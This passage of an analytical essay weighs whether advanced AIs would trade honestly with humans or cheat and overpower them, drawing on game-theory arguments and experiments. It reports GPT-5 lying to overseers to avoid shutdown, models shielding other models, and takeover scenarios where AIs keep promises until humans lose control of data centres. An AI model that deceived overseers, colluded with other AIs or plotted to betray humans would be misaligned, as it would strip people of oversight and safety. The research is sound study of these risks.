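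Guive asks why the world should divide between humans and AIs instead of into alliances that each included both. He notes that most divisions between groups never lead to a war of extermination. He thinks humans would make the division between themselves and AIs more obvious by denying AIs all rights, and compares this to slave revolts in which the rebels killed free people indiscriminately.

AIs could cheat humans without hating them or going to war with them as a group. They would only need a convenient exception to honest dealing that each AI expected the others to accept, like the one the United States found when it broke its treaties with Native nations. Such an exception would be harder to maintain if the distinction between humans and AIs blurred. Guive and Filan discussed digital copies of human brains, which might be as easy to inspect and upgrade as any AI. An AI that was unsure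 whether such a copy counted as human would also have reason to wonder how safe it was from being cheated itself.

A could also protect itself by bargaining while it was still useful. It could demand that the treaty bot guarantee its savings permanently, and the AIs could write that guarantee without mentioning humans. Whether they could trust the guarantee would again depend on how good their inspection was.

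### Amazon and the ice-cream seller

Another objection to Guive is that humans don't respect the property of animals, and AIs might be as far above humans as humans are above ants. Guive replies, following the researcher Katja Grace, that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. If ants could understand an offer, people could pay them to clean the insides of pipes. Humans can understand an offer, so AIs could trade with them.

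Filan suspected that AIs would come to rely on arrangements that humans could understand no better than an ant understands a joint-stock company. Guive replied that a man selling ice cream on a beach might study Amazon's corporate structure for ten years and still not understand it, yet Amazon does not take his cart. Guive thought people can take part in whatever level of commerce they understand, provided that they and the more sophisticated traders began in the same system of property.

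The ice-cream seller is a good counterexample to the idea that sophisticated organisations must rob simple ones. But if Amazon took his cart, he could go to the police, who don't work for Amazon, and a court would apply the same law to both. The example is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if companies like Amazon ran the police and courts themselves. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines something closer to that case, a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions, while humans are supposed to obey them. It predicts that humans would soon hold almost all the real power despite the laws.

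### Salib and Goldstein's argument from trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) also propose property and contract rights for AIs, but their argument does not depend on what AIs learn from watching one another. They model humans and AIs as two players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. Each gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

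They don't think a right not to be shut down would be enough to change this. Humans would have to give up something to honour it, so AIs would doubt that humans meant to. It also works only with some payoffs. Humans who exploited obedient AIs would have to leave them more than 1,000, or the AIs would rebel. The humans would also have to keep more than 3,000 themselves, or they would gain nothing by exploiting the AIs. Both conditions can be met when there is 5,000 to divide, but not when there is 3,999.

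A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be worthless, because the victim of a breach would not survive to sue. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on many small contracts. For example, humans might provide computing power and AIs a cure for a cancer. Both sides gain from each exchange, and an attack would end all the exchanges.

Suppose this trade is worth 600 a season to the AIs (an invented figure). If future seasons are together worth four times the next one, as in the original example, peace is worth 3,000 + 2,400 = 5,400 to them, more than the 5,000 they could get by attacking. If the trade is worth only 400 a season, peace is worth 4,600 and they attack. Even at 600, they should keep the peace only if they expect humans to keep it too.

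In this argument, AIs treat humans fairly to keep their repeat business, which can protect humans even if the carry-over is zero. The argument fails if humans have nothing left to sell, but Salib and Goldstein expect that to take longer than many people think. Even if AIs become better than humans at everything, they may still gain by leaving some work to humans and spending their own time on what they do best. Guive's argument is meant to hold even after human labour has lost all its value and humans, like the passing strangers in the earlier examples, have no repeat business to offer.

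### How many AIs, and what humans could still do

All of this assumes there are several AIs. If one AI controls everything, it has no trading partners to alarm, so its reputation doesn't matter. *If Anyone Builds It* considers this quite possible but calls it "a hard call". It counts any number of copies working toward the same goal as one AI, and adds that several AIs might merge or build a single successor.

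Guive sees a 5 to 10 per cent chance of runaway software self-improvement that could produce a dominant AI, and agrees that property rights would not help in that case. In the interview he puts the risk of human extinction or something comparable at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if people follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

The variety of AIs matters as well as their number. If the AIs all had similar abilities and expected to keep them, none would have much reason to see itself in the humans' position. Guive's argument therefore depends on a range of AIs, some of which expect others to overtake them. But a world with many kinds of AI also has more potential thieves. Filan worried that each AI might have a small chance, perhaps 0.5 per cent, of taking some human property, and that once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. At that rate, if 139 AIs decide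 independently, it is more likely than not that at least one will steal.

Guive found this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. Filan replied that the United States would have had difficulty policing Andrew Jackson because he was its president.

Humans might also be able to defend themselves. Guive points out that weak groups often inflict heavy losses on conquerors through insurgency, even when they are defeated. Filan thought that richer AIs would have more for humans to destroy, though they might also be much better at guarding it. To defend themselves, earlier outsiders needed proof of who had wronged them, something of value within reach, and enough unity to act together. Humans still own the data centres that AIs run on and could withhold them, but an AI that planned to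 betray humans could keep its promises until humans no longer owned them.

The ability to strike back can also make conflict more likely. Salib and Goldstein observe that a side that is stronger now but expects to weaken has a reason to attack before it loses its advantage. Humans would be in that position if they believed that AIs would soon be beyond their control, and an AI that knew this would have less reason to wait.

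## What tests of current AI systems show

*If Anyone Builds It* and Guive argue about AIs far more capable than today's, but researchers can already test whether current language models treat humans worse than they treat other AIs. In some of these tests, the models have treated humans better.

How much people can rely on a model's good behavior toward them depends on its cause. Developers train models to be helpful and honest with people, so a model may behave well out of habit, whether or not anyone would find out. Like a conscience, that habit can protect even a passing stranger, though further training could weaken it. A model may also behave well strategically, because it expects to lose something if it is caught, and that honesty lasts only while humans can penalize dishonesty.

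### Sharing points with an outsider

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adapted an experiment by the psychologist Henri Tajfel on whether people favour their own group even when the groups are meaningless. The researchers ran 64 agents on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. In one table, column 1 gave the first recipient 18 points and the second 6, column 7 gave them 12 each, and column 13 gave them 7 and 18. The agent received nothing from its choice. It had no information about the recipients except their groups, and its choice was anonymous to them.

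In the all-agent condition, the researchers randomly split the agents into two groups. When both recipients came from the same group, the agents' choices averaged close to column 7. When only one recipient came from the agent's own group, the average in this table fell to 4.17, close to column 4, which gives the insider 15 and the outsider 9.

In the other condition, all 64 agents formed one group, and the researchers told them the other group was entirely human. The favouritism disappeared. The table below shows the average column when one recipient was an insider and the other an outsider. Lower numbers favour the insider. When both recipients came from the same group, the averages ranged from about 6.5 to 7.1.

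| Cost to the outsider of favouring the insider | Outsiders are agents | Outsiders described as human |
|---|---|---|
| High | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Medium | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Low | 2.84 | 6.95 |

The agents did not discriminate against humans in this comparison, despite the paper's title. The title refers to a further warning that they might do so if they came to doubt that the humans were real.

Because the choices were anonymous, no agent could improve its reputation by treating humans fairly. Wang and colleagues attribute the fairness to a norm about humans that the model learned in training, which seems the most likely explanation. The favouritism among agents could be partly strategic. Each agent was told that its own result depended on how others allocated points, so it might have favoured its group in the hope that fellow members would do the same. Yamagishi explained favouritism among people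 in a similar way.

It is less clear that the agents were favouring other AIs. The published prompts cast each agent as a pupil at a boarding school and don't mention AI. One agent explained that it wanted to reward "my classmate in Group A", so gpt-4o-mini may have been imitating a child who sides with classmates. The 64 agents were also copies of one model, so their responses are more like repeated answers from one person than answers from 64 people.

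Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, asked 77 language models to complete sentences such as "We are...". Nearly all the base models, which have only learned to predict text, favoured their own group and disparaged others. Only some of the models further trained to follow instructions did so. This fits the idea that models learn this bias from human writing and that later training can reduce it.

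### Lying to a human and to an AI

An informal test published online also found that GPT-5, when it had a reason to lie, deceived an AI overseer more often (94 per cent of attempts) than a human one (56 per cent). GPT-5 played an AI team leader at a fictional company who had caused a failure by wrongly dismissing a warning. Admitting this might lead the company to shut it down or reduce its role. According to the prompt, the overseer would accept its report without checking.

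In another version, the overseer was always an AI, but a senior director stood behind the review without reading the report or deciding anything. GPT-5 lied in 45 of 50 attempts when the director was an AI and in 29 of 50 when the director was human. A director who never reads the report can't catch the lie, so the difference looks more like a trained reluctance to deceive people than an attempt to avoid getting caught. But GPT-5 may have thought someone might check, or expected a human to have more power to punish it later.

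A model that deceives humans more than half the time is hardly loyal to them. The test also covered only GPT-5 in two similar situations. The experimenter could not get usable results from newer models because they too often suspected they were being tested. A model that suspects a test has a strategic reason to be honest, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

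Both tests are evidence against the idea that an AI would be honest with other AIs but dishonest with humans. They don't refute *If Anyone Builds It*, which predicts that AIs will keep their word to one another once they can verify each other's intentions and have something to gain, because GPT-5 could not inspect its overseer and had no deal to protect. Models have also reportedly shielded other models, which would be closer to the loyalty that the website predicts.

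### Whose sales pitch a model prefers

A model that never lies to humans could still prefer to trade with AIs. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five language models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and the other by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each pair appeared in both orders, because some models tend to pick whatever comes first. Human research assistants also chose between the descriptions without knowing who had written them.

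| Item and writer | Models that chose the machine's text | Humans who chose the machine's text |
|---|---|---|
| Product, GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Product, GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Paper, GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Paper, GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Film, GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Film, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The comparison with humans is meant to separate bias from quality. If GPT-4 simply wrote better advertisements, people should have preferred them too, but they did not prefer the product advertisements it wrote. The study used only 13 human judges, six for each kind of item, and Laurito and colleagues call this part of it preliminary.

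The experiment also can't show that the models favoured AI-written texts because AIs wrote them, since nobody told the models who the writers were. *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025) suggests that the preference may not come from recognising AI authorship.

A model that recognised its own kind might like its own writing best. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) tested this using 21,828 choices from the same experiment. After allowing for how much the models as a whole liked each writer's texts and how much each model liked machine-written text in general, he found that models chose their own text only about 2 percentage points more often, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment had a good chance of detecting a preference of 3.4 points or more, so a smaller one could still exist.

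Żatuchin found a much larger preference, about 15 points, in an older experiment where models answered questions using either a passage found by search or one written by a model. But a passage that a model writes for itself repeats the answer the model would already give, so the model may have preferred the passage because the answers matched.

Labels can also bias models against AI writing. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had 556 people and 13 models compare passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with GPT-4's versions. According to Princeton CDH's *New research shows everyone prefers human writers, including AI!* (2025), the researchers sometimes labelled GPT-4's text as human-written. Both people and models showed a strong bias towards text labelled as human-written.

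Models seem to prefer text written in a machine's style, but also text attributed to a human. Neither preference looks strategic, since a model choosing between two texts in these experiments has no reputation to protect. Style may matter more for a human seller, because advertisements rarely say who wrote them. The seller could lose sales to a machine-written advertisement even if the model choosing between them has no bias against humans.

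A seller could pay a model to write his advertisement, a cost that Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax". A seller who loses a sale this way has not been cheated, since a buyer that picks someone else's product has broken no promise.

### Testing honesty in a market of agents

Researchers can test whether models keep promises only in a market where the models can break them. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which AI agents representing customers and businesses find one another, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and make purchases. It uses invented customers and businesses so that researchers can measure how much the market benefits each side and how easily someone can manipulate the agents.

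Researchers could measure the carry-over directly in a market like this. Suppose a selling agent takes a customer's money and sends nothing. The researchers could tell some buying agents that the customer was human and others that it was an AI, then count how many in each group stop buying from the seller. If the seller lost half as much business over a human victim as over an AI victim, the buyers would be applying a double standard, whatever the seller's motives.

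The same market could help distinguish trained habits from strategy. Researchers could tell the seller in half the trials that other buyers will hear about each sale, and in the rest that nobody will. If the seller cheats only when sales are secret, it is protecting its reputation, but if it is honest in both conditions, it either has a trained habit of honesty or is acting as if someone may be watching. Researchers would also need to record its conduct toward customers, suppliers and rivals separately, because a model that has learned to be polite to customers might still lie to a supplier.

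### How people treat machines

People also apply a double standard to machines. In an earlier American study, Karpus and others found that people readily exploit a machine that cooperates with them. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the experiment with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans.

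In one game, the first player can either stop, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first with nothing. The points are worth real money to the human players. Each person plays only once, so nobody has a reputation to protect. The AI player made the cooperative choice as often as humans in the same role had.

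Americans in the second role shared the points 75 per cent of the time when a human had trusted them, but only 34 per cent of the time when an AI had. In Japan the figures were 66 and 56 per cent. The second player already knew that the first had cooperated, so the Americans weren't keeping the points to protect themselves from an AI they distrusted.

On these figures, an AI that wanted points should trust Japanese players but not Americans. It can have 30 points for certain by declining to trust. Trusting an American would earn it 70 about a third of the time, or 24 on average, while trusting a Japanese player would earn it 39 on average. A human could expect about 52 from trusting an American. Many Americans therefore did not return a machine's trust, which is much how the man with the later harvest expected his neighbour to treat him.

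Guilt seems to explain at least part of the difference between the countries. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, compared with 2.5 for Japanese players. Feeling little guilt is reasonable in a laboratory game, where a machine loses nothing when it gets no points, but an AI agent in a real market usually spends somebody's money.

Karpus and colleagues conclude that people in Japan do not exploit machines more than humans. This is a little too strong, because the sample was small enough that the study could have missed a fairly large real difference. The gap in Japan was ten percentage points, which was not statistically significant. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States.

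*Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* also compared Americans and Japanese. When the other player came from a different culture, people cooperated 41 per cent of the time with humans and 34 per cent with machines. The emotions the other player showed made a larger difference. People cooperated 45 per cent of the time when those emotions were cooperative and 29 per cent when they were competitive. The emotions a machine shows may therefore affect cooperation more than the fact that it is a machine.

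Human exploitation of machines is a problem for Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because an AI should keep the peace only if it expects humans to keep it too. Nobody punished people for exploiting machines in these games, whereas courts could punish people who broke contracts with AIs. But if the AI is right to expect that most people would cheat it whenever they could, then humans are being honest with it only for strategic reasons, and they would be foolish to rely on that kind of honesty from an AI.

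### What a reputation attaches to

Reputation can keep an AI agent honest only if its past conduct is evidence of what it will do next. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that it often isn't. An agent consists of a language model plus its instructions, memory, tools and the software that runs them. Its operator can change any of these overnight while the agent keeps its name and rating. One name may also cover several models working together. A lender at a medieval fair had trouble finding out where a borrower came from, but he could at least expect to be dealing with the same person if the borrower returned the next year.

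This matters whether a model's honesty is a trained habit or a strategy. If a model is honest with humans because of its training, that honesty is specific to the model and perhaps to particular instructions. An operator who replaces the model may lose the honesty too, and customers who rely on the old ratings won't know.

An operator can also abandon a bad name and start again under a new one. The trader in the first example gains an extra 2 by cheating and would lose future trade worth 4 if everyone then shunned her. If she can return next season as an unknown newcomer whom everyone trusts at once, she loses nothing. To deter her, the others would have to make every newcomer trade without profit for a time. She would lose 1.95 over three such seasons, slightly less than she gains by cheating, and 2.36 over four, which would be enough to deter her. Honest newcomers would lose the same amount.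 Hu and colleagues cite a proof by Friedman and Resnick that when new names are free, no arrangement does better than imposing this kind of initial loss on newcomers.

Copying weakens even that defence. If extra copies cost almost nothing to run, an operator can have a dozen work through their unprofitable seasons while the first is still trading. When the first one cheats and loses its reputation, another is ready to replace it. Someone could also create a close imitation of a trusted agent that behaves differently where it matters, and gain customers from the resemblance.

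Hu and colleagues also think that reputation depends on having a body. People dread exclusion and learn from it, whereas a language model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so a bad rating neither hurts the model nor teaches it anything lasting. This argument seems to conflate suffering from a loss with being able to foresee and avoid it. Greif's agents are honest because they can foresee losing work, and a program that could predict the same loss, and had been built to avoid it, would not need to suffer. It is enough that whoever decides how the agent behaves loses when it cheats.

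At present, the party held responsible for an AI agent is usually its operator, who can be sued or lose customers. Hu and colleagues accept that this works for now, but they expect it to work less well as agents hire or create other agents and some end up with no clear owner. They discuss a proposal from Arbel, Goldstein and Salib for "algorithmic corporations", which humans would own and AIs would run. Such a company could hold property, sign contracts and go to court, so a cheated customer could seize its property even if the AI running it had changed, a security similar to what community responsibility gave medieval lenders.

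Outsiders might occasionally benefit from agents being copies of the same model. Most of the agents in a 2025 index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. If one of them cheats a human, customers learn something about every other agent that uses the same model, and the model's developer could lose far more business than the fraud was worth. But the developer can blame the operator's instructions, and the customer can't easily check.

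Hu and colleagues would rather tie an agent's name to its exact configuration with a cryptographic proof, so that any change to its model, instructions, tools or memory resets its rating. They acknowledge that it is hard to decide how small a change should count. If one new memory resets the rating, no working agent will build up a record, but if small changes don't count, an operator can make an agent dishonest through a series of them without resetting its rating.

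They therefore want software to monitor agents as they work and stop any that depart from their declared behaviour. That could protect a human who has no repeat business to offer and no standing among AIs, provided the declared behaviour forbids cheating him.
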